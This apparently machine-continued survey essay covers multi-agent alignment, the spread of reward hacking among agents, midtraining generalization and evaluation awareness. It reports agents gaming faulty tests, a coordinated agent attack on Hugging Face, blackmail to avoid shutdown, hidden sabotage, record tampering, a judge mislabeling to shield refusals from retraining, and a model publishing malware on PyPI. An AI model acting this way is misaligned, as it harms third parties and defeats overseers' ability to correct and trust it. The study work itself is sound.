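An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each actor, such that no actor can gain by changing only its own. Every finite Markov game has at least one equilibrium, but many have several, and a small difference at the start can determine which one the actors reach. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this sensitivity in 1978 with a threshold model.

Suppose a city has 100 restaurants. Each overbooks tonight if enough others did so last night, because customers who were turned away now hold backup reservations elsewhere. One restaurant always overbooks. Two have a threshold of 2, meaning they overbook if at least two other restaurants did, and the remaining 97 have thresholds of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99. At first only one restaurant overbooks, and this can continue forever.

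Two launches of a booking system are identical except that, in the second, a bug makes the most reluctant restaurant overbook on the first night. The two restaurants with a threshold of two have now seen two others overbook, so they do the same on the second night. The reluctant restaurant stops, but three restaurants are now overbooking, which brings in a fourth, then a fifth. By the 99th night, all 100 are overbooking. Fixing the bug on the second day doesn't prevent this, and 99 restaurants would have to stop on the same night to restore the original state.

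*Solipsistic Superintelligence* defines equilibrium selection risk as the loss of social welfare when a deployment moves a society from one equilibrium to another. In this example, the booking system needs no harmful goal and does not contribute to the spread after the first night. An early accident determines the lasting outcome, as in lock-in between competing technologies.

### Does aligning each system align the whole?

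Großmann argues that even if every AI system meets its specification, a group of them may not, and that a well-behaved group may still harm the society around it.

One of Großmann's examples is predictive policing. When more police are sent to an area, they observe more crime there, and using a model trained on those observations leads to still more police being sent. Another example is a small hacking group that faces unfamiliar software. An aligned assistant might explain the software's design and help interpret its logs. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they could enable an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

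Interactions between AI systems can have similar effects. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies populations of agents that influence one another's opinions. As Großmann summarizes it, an agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default position, and conformity can drive a population to the opposite position. The study predicts when this happens using a phase diagram, a tool from statistical physics.

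Developers could try to align groups of agents as well as individual agents, but Großmann argues that the problem returns when those groups interact with institutions and face changing incentives. Developers therefore need separate evidence of safety at each level.

This is a sound argument that aligning individual systems doesn't guarantee an aligned group, but it doesn't show that groups of aligned systems usually fail. Großmann concedes that none of the cited experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, and that alignment is still important for controlling risk. The best reply is that individual alignment may be necessary but not sufficient, just as aircraft makers need sound parts but still test the assembled aircraft.

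Developers can likewise train and test groups of agents. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* proposes dynamic evaluation, in which the other actors in a test update their policies in response to the system. The score then describes the whole group's behavior. It is hard to make simulated people and competitors react as real ones would, and the paper finds that no existing method meets all its requirements. Recent, simpler experiments with groups of language models show how much testing a model alone can miss.

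### Responsibility in teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical specifications less well. Agents that worked on narrow subtasks overlooked constraints on the whole project.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a manager agent and eight coder agents, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000 per patient, with treatment costing \$4,000 and discharge \$500. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test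 patients had sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of how its teams will perform on another.

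On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team across models, and diffusion of responsibility explained much of this gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. Among runs that matched on all three behaviors, the difference was only 4 points, so these behaviors accounted for 84% of the 24-point gap. The link was much weaker for the recommender.

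A statistical adjustment like this can't prove causation, but the results of the attempted fixes support a causal explanation. The most reliable fix was to appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. For sepsis, this brought every model's teams back to the level of single agents. Group chat, mutual review and telling every coder to take responsibility did not reliably do this.

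The safety score rewards caution, so a program that treated everyone would get full marks. The gap shows that teams balanced lives against money differently than a single agent did, and the study treats the single agent's balance as the right one.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents also learn from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions that forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

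Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted cheats in the record to test their effect directly:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
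| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An agent tested alone never sees a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. Its test results therefore come from the test distribution $P$, while its teammates' behavior in deployment creates a different distribution, $Q$. A first cheat is more likely in a larger team. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did, and the rest could then copy it.

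Catching cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. The effect of warnings depended on their timing and on how the record labeled the cheat. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

Vaid planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so this kind of contagion isn't inevitable.

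Individual alignment still made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This supports the reply to Großmann. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so a model's resistance to copying cheats may depend on the setting.

### Agents with different users

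The agents in those teams shared a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that served different people and drew on the same limited resource. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a release deadline, patients sharing a clinic calendar, and friends sharing an order or booking.

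The table shows how well each arrangement did when communication was allowed. The figures for computing and releases are shares of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while rebooking any patient they displaced.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
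| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the computing task, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents overstepped instead, stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so a better total score can hide the fact that an agent wronged a particular user.

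In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a special request, which the coordinator honored about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often committed before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request in 73% of cases, compared with 45% in a rerun without the rule.

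Other fixes were equally specific. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, above the coordinator's. For computing budgets, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but not teams of 16. These results suggest that groups can improve a great deal once someone has identified what is going wrong. But rival companies may never agree on a lead agent, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces often won't have one.

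### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI formed an unplanned group. The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research and two staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another.

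About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, appointed coordinators and developed rules for managing shared tools. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task. They joined it because they expected it to help the group's cheating research and were inclined to help their peers. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

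Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest, and others pressed them to volunteer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents directed most of their deception at the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Participation rose quickly once the attack began to work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. This resembles the spread in Vaid's networks, but the incident had no control group. Most of the activity came from copies of a single internal model, which might have made the same choice independently. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and they didn't examine how training had produced the behavior.

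OpenAI had designed the exercises as separate trials, but they became parts of one shared history for the agents on the board. The 700 out of 1,200 agents that joined therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an isolated agent would attack a company. Tests of isolated agents also could not have measured how this group would behave.

### Learning after deployment

If other actors keep adapting, a system that stops learning at release will fall behind. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that a deployed agent should keep learning whenever it falls short of the best possible policy and still receives a reward signal. They argue that the agent's environment will keep changing because its own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals, and new situations arise. They accept that a program has nothing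 left to learn once it has solved checkers.

One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions to each version and update it within about two hours. The updated system made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions.

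Another example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes which later matches are possible. A version that learned from results as they arrived added more than \$30 million in annual revenue.

Both systems receive quick feedback on decisions that are individually minor. In this low-stakes setting, a learner that is corrected after each mistake can do very well. But acceptance and revenue are imperfect measures of what users want, and a system that learns from them continuously has more opportunities to raise them by changing its users.

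When a model keeps learning after deployment, earlier test results describe a version that is no longer in use. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test conversations without a violation, which shows that its violation rate is below 0.03%. If each update changes its replies in at most 0.1% of conversations, the rate could rise by up to 0.1 percentage points per update. After a day with 12 updates, the upper bound would be 1.23%, about 40 times as high. To restore the original bound for every version, the developer would need 120,000 test conversations a day without a violation. Lyft's developers, who tested their system extensively before its global release, remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

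An agent can also unlearn good conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and learns from how often its environment rewards each. In a simple version, the agent starts with one imagined reward for each option, then experiences 100 situations in which people reward only good conduct, after which it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it then moves to an environment that rewards only task completion, it breaks the rule 10% of the time after ten more experiences and half the time after 100.

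An agent with 1,000 experiences of good conduct instead of 100 would reach the halfway point after 1,000 task-only experiences. But this protection depends on memory. An agent that remembers only its latest 50 experiences would break the rule 98% of the time after 50 task-only ones. Brennan and colleagues found that memory also mattered in small neural networks, though they don't claim that language models work the same way.

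Vaid's experiments suggest that an agent's memory can preserve bad conduct too. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem also had an empty record. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, but it would also have erased anything useful that the notes left out.

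Brennan and colleagues also consider making a rule a fixed prohibition, which later experience can't weaken. This suits conduct where a single violation could end the deployment and the developer is confident about the rule. But a mistaken prohibition is just as permanent. For example, if an office agent may never email strangers, later training can't lead it to leak a customer list to them, but the agent also can't reply to new customers.

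## How far trained alignment has been found to generalize

A developer can prohibit the errors it foresees, but preventing the rest depends on alignment generalization, the extent to which behavior trained in some situations stays as intended in situations unlike them. In 2026 several groups measured this by training a model on one kind of situation and testing it on another. They deliberately weakened the assumption that deployment cases come from the training distribution $P$.

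### Training close to the test

In 2025 researchers placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this behavior in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat, while the dilemmas required the model to act through tools.

To reduce misconduct, they first had Claude generate dilemmas similar to those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Although every transcript showed the right action, the average rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly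 three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

But training on cases similar to those in the test did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations far from its training data. Such training causes much the same problem as training on the test cases themselves, because the test score improves but no longer measures anything broader.

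The researchers got better results from training data that looked less like the test, using conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1%, matching the largest set of imitation dilemmas with 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, as the misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each reply with the constitution in view.

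Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also generalized. It reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other dilemmas. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

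### Teaching the specification first

Training on documents of this kind usually happens during midtraining, the stage between pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text, and fine-tuning, when it learns from examples of good responses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to teach models the reasons behind examples they would see later.

In a toy experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical data expressing preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.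 The cheese data fit both values, so the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned.

The researchers then trained two Qwen models, each with 32 billion parameters, on documents about a specification and on short conversations that followed it. They tested the models as email agents that have a chance to do harm after discovering they may be replaced. The rate of harmful behavior fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

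The test differed from training more in format than in subject. The specification covered fear of termination and the idea that ends justify means, which are the temptations the email agent faces. The result is therefore good evidence that alignment transfers from conversation to action, but weaker evidence that it transfers to temptations the developer didn't foresee.

Li and colleagues also compared specifications that shared the same five rules. Some models trained on the rules alone reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harm. In one model, explaining each rule reduced the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding the same length of more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

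Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a weaker effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that make the aligned choice in fictional scenarios. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that make the misaligned choice, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, without safety training.

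On multiple-choice questions about the same scenarios, the three copies scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In most chat tests, the copies trained on stories of aligned and misaligned AIs scored about the same, and in tests of agents the average scores of all three were indistinguishable. On a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs, the copy trained on stories of misaligned AIs did better than the copy trained on stories of aligned ones.

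Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined how much contrary evidence midtraining could withstand in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026). They invented a shipping world in which a dispatcher assigns crews to voyages, either by following a Charter with rules about qualifications and fair turns or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained their largest model, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. In a second version, 164 of the 8,192 examples instead favored the opposite motive.

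| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it when all examples fit both motives | Choices that follow it when 2% of examples contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The researchers also tested, without the conflict, whether documents can teach rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. Fine-tuning covered five of the Charter's seven clauses. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

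### Why midtraining helped in some studies and not in others

These results are easier to reconcile if we treat midtraining as setting the initial odds between explanations of the later data. An example that fits both motives leaves the odds unchanged. If a follower of either motive makes the choice that motive favors 99% of the time, each example that fits only profit multiplies the odds in favor of profit by 99. Baines and colleagues used 164 such examples, but four would reverse the odds even if the documents had made the Charter a million times more likely than profit, because $99^4$ is about 96 million.

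The comparison shows why a small share of the data can matter so much, though neural networks don't literally calculate these odds. Profit fit every example in the mixed set, while the Charter fit only 98%. The same sensitivity is useful when the few decisive examples favor the intended goal, as in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels made the agent go for it much more often.

In the successful experiments, later training didn't contradict the documents. Li and colleagues followed the documents with conversations that demonstrated the specification, while OpenAI used long training on tasks mostly unrelated to conduct. The form of later training also seems to matter. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning in a Gemma model, the uplift from the Charter documents fell from 34% to 8%, even though the examples still fit both motives.

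The documents also differed. OpenAI's described fictional AIs facing particular choices, while Anthropic's explained the character and values that Claude should have. No study varied all these factors together, so their relative importance is uncertain. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, and they acknowledge that frontier laboratories may have better methods.

In the shipping experiment, the model that followed the Charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time described and endorsed it about equally often in chat, so ordinary questions would not have revealed the change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young likewise warn that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it behaves as an agent. OpenAI's three copies fit this pattern, since they differed on multiple-choice questions but not in tests of agents.

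### Rewarding good conduct in one domain

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the Charter documents, but it can also teach good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

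The model trained on the new data did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built separately, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gains on a representative set of ten tests, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the reward rather than the subject matter.

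The most informative version trained the model only on conversations about health. Scores improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one of those 17, which gives the model coding problems it can only pass by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The health training contained no such problems, so the model must have learned something broader than how to give good medical advice.

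Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that these tests may be closer to training than they appear. A coding test and a medical conversation look different, but both may reward the same tendency to be honest. If alignment consists of a few such tendencies, a moderate number of training domains could cover many situations. Their data support this idea only modestly. Across OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment tests was 0.107, although a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation.

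More frequent refusals explain part of the change in behavior. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused.

Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real users. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. This suggests that a developer shouldn't expect the 9.1-point overall average to apply to ordinary traffic, although it doesn't prove that the benefit is smaller in real use, because the tests measure different things.

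The new training also seemed to make good behavior harder to remove. After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. Because the comparison model had undergone no reinforcement learning at all, the difference may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than to the traits it rewarded.

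### Predicting where misalignment spreads

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad advice in one subject, also starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues asked in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* whether one could predict where this happens before fine-tuning begins.

A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The researchers averaged the representations of the harmful training prompts and measured how far 822 ordinary user prompts lay from that average. If $z(x)$ is the representation of prompt $x$ and $\bar z$ is the average, the distance is

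$$d(x)=1-\frac{z(x)\cdot\bar z}{\lVert z(x)\rVert\,\lVert\bar z\rVert}$$

They then fine-tuned the models and had another AI rate how harmful each answer was. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because they use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer of each model.

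Developers could use such a predictor to focus testing on the riskiest prompts. Suppose a fine-tuned model misbehaves on 2% of nearby prompts and 0.01% of distant ones. Testing a thousand nearby prompts would find about 20 failures, but testing a thousand distant ones would have a 90% chance of finding none. Developers could also send nearby prompts to a person or a different model. All this requires only the training data and a sample of prompts, both available before fine-tuning.

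Unlike the Ben-David bound, however, this distance only correlates with harm, so it can rank prompts by expected harm but cannot guarantee a limit on risk. To get such a limit, a developer would have to use labeled cases from deployment to choose a cutoff, and the limit would hold only while deployment stayed the same.

The predictor also fails for small changes in wording. When the researchers paraphrased questions or added random tokens to the end, answers often became much more or less harmful, but the change in distance hardly predicted the direction (correlations of −0.23 to 0.07). A more detailed predictor did better (0.33 to 0.75), but fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so a developer can't use it as an advance warning. The theorem about agents that ask for help assumes that similar situations are similarly safe, but in these experiments two questions with nearly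 the same meaning could produce very different behavior.

The study covers only supervised fine-tuning on harmful data. None of the studies of good behavior tested whether the same distance predicts where that behavior weakens.

### Failures found by searching

A developer can also look for failures directly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated workplace scenarios and adjusted them until some model behaved badly. An auditing model simulated the people and tools in each scenario, and the researchers ran each finished scenario 20 times per model. Because they searched for failures, the rates they found are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in real use.

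In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment at an AI laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them, for example by replacing a file so that the experiment appeared to succeed while doing nothing. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once. The other ten models never hid an action, but zero in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 14% for any one of them.

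In another scenario, a founder asks an agent to hide a \$35,000 payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Some models made the opposite mistake. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop, and nobody could have undone the warning if its suspicions had been wrong.

Opus 4.8 behaved well in the fraud scenario but did much worse as a judge of other models. It read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label them as compliant or noncompliant. The correct label was always "noncompliant". When the prompt explained that this label would be used to train the refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt explained that the correct label would protect the refusals, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the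 time.

A clearer definition of noncompliance greatly reduced mislabeling. When given the original definition and an option to decline, Claude judges usually declined, but most of them still mislabeled some transcripts. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider important, so the lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models are more reliable in general.

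The labeling experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that the world doesn't change in response to the model. Developers increasingly use AI judges to select training data. A judge that changes its labels to influence training could make the next model share its preferences, and later judges might then approve of the result.

### When a model recognizes a test

Simulated workplaces are informative only if a model would behave the same way in a real one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, breaks this link. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $u$ when it takes a situation for a test and at rate $v$ when it takes it for real. Let $r$ be the share of tests that it recognizes, and $m$ the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. Its rates of misconduct are then

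$$R_{\text{test}}=ru+(1-r)v,\qquad R_{\text{use}}=mu+(1-m)v$$

and the test misses the real rate by

$$R_{\text{use}}-R_{\text{test}}=(r-m)(v-u)$$

The two rates agree only if the model behaves the same way in both cases or can't distinguish them. Suppose it always behaves well in conversations it thinks are tests ($u=0$) and never mistakes real use for a test ($m=0$). Ten thousand test conversations without a violation would normally put an upper bound of about 300 per million on the violation rate. If the model recognizes 90% of tests, the bound rises to about 3,000 per million. If it recognizes all of them, the tests provide no useful bound, however many the developer runs. In Kaur's argument, the dangerous set $A$ would then contain every situation that doesn't look like a test.

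Developers can't measure $r$ just by reading a model's reasoning, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that suppressed the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so part of its good behavior had depended on recognizing the test.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found an improvement on 14 of 16 tests that used prompts from real conversations. This is reassuring because such prompts make tests harder to recognize. Tests of agents are harder to disguise because they require a whole simulated workplace.

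Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the laboratory scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. There were too few runs to show a difference, but there is no sign that suspecting a test made the model more careful.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

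A model that behaves worse in simulations is dangerous if it mistakes the real world for a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

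In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the original model had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1%.

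The researchers replayed parts of the transcript with changes. When they strengthened the evidence at one decisive point, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its route to PyPI only after an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

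Training may have encouraged Mythos 5 to assume it was in a simulation, because many training environments are simulations and the assumption was usually right. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by saying that a website was only simulated. Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it regrets removing some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it had no legitimate solution. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

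Tests before release did not reveal that the problem was this severe. None had combined a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had written that the environment was simulated, which was true. This result is hard to interpret because the models may be safer in real use than in the test, but only if they can reliably tell the two apart.

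The incidents also cast doubt on the assumptions that recorded history is representative and that errors average out. One model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real, but when researchers replayed that moment many times, it stopped in only about 5% of replays. The errors did not average out, since Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted a user account.

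### Does capability or alignment generalize further?

Mythos 5's hacking skills worked on the real internet, but its restraint failed there. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had predicted in 2022 that capabilities would generalize further than alignment. He argued that reality corrects false beliefs and bad plans whatever an agent's goals are, so training on many tasks leads toward the same general skills. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs elsewhere. Natural selection, for instance, shaped humans to leave descendants. The intelligence it produced was useful even on the moon, but people still invented contraception because they wanted things other than as many descendants as possible.

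Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment is likely to generalize further than capabilities. He reasoned that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and that a model's training text contains a great deal about what people value. In his view, a model can therefore learn human values early and apply them widely, while it needs further knowledge to become competent in each new field.

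The 2026 results support Millidge's view that models learn about values easily and that some of this learning transfers to behavior. Training on health conversations reduced cheating in code, and a small amount of ethical advice improved agents' conduct. But a model can know a value without acting on it. The shipping model could still explain the Charter after it had mostly stopped following it, and some Gemma models cited Charter rules in their reasoning before choosing profit.

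The PyPI incident fits the mechanism that Soares described. When an email provider rejected its registration, Mythos 5 could see that the attempt had failed and try another. It got no comparable signal that a step was forbidden, so it had feedback at every step on whether its methods worked but hardly any on whether it should continue.

None of these studies settles the dispute, because none measured how quickly capabilities and aligned behavior each decline as the same situations become less like training. Newer Claude models are more capable than older ones and also show less biased reasoning, so alignment doesn't inevitably get worse as capability grows. However, Anthropic suspects that changes in its training produced this improvement, in which case it doesn't show that alignment generalizes by itself. Soares was also mainly concerned with future systems whose capabilities suddenly become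 far more general, and tests of current models can't rule out such a jump.

### Whether anything adapted to the model

None of these studies let the environment adapt to a model over time. Many of the test environments responded to the model within a single run. Simulated coworkers answered messages, and in the real incident PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. But each run began from the same starting point, and no population of users, competitors or institutions changed its habits because of the model. The tests based on real conversations used past conversations, so the users never saw the new model's replies.

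The incidents do show a model's own actions becoming part of the input it later responds to. Mythos 5 stopped its attack in 90% of replays when the last thing it had received was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The model's reasoning could also mislead an overseer. A monitoring system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it.

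The experiments in which cheating spread among agents came closer to the missing test, because each agent's work became part of what later agents saw, but the models weren't retrained on the results. In the labeling experiment, judges were told that their labels would shape future models, but nobody trained a model on those labels. A direct test would have to release a model to real users, wait for them to adapt, retrain it on what they then do, and check its conduct after each round.
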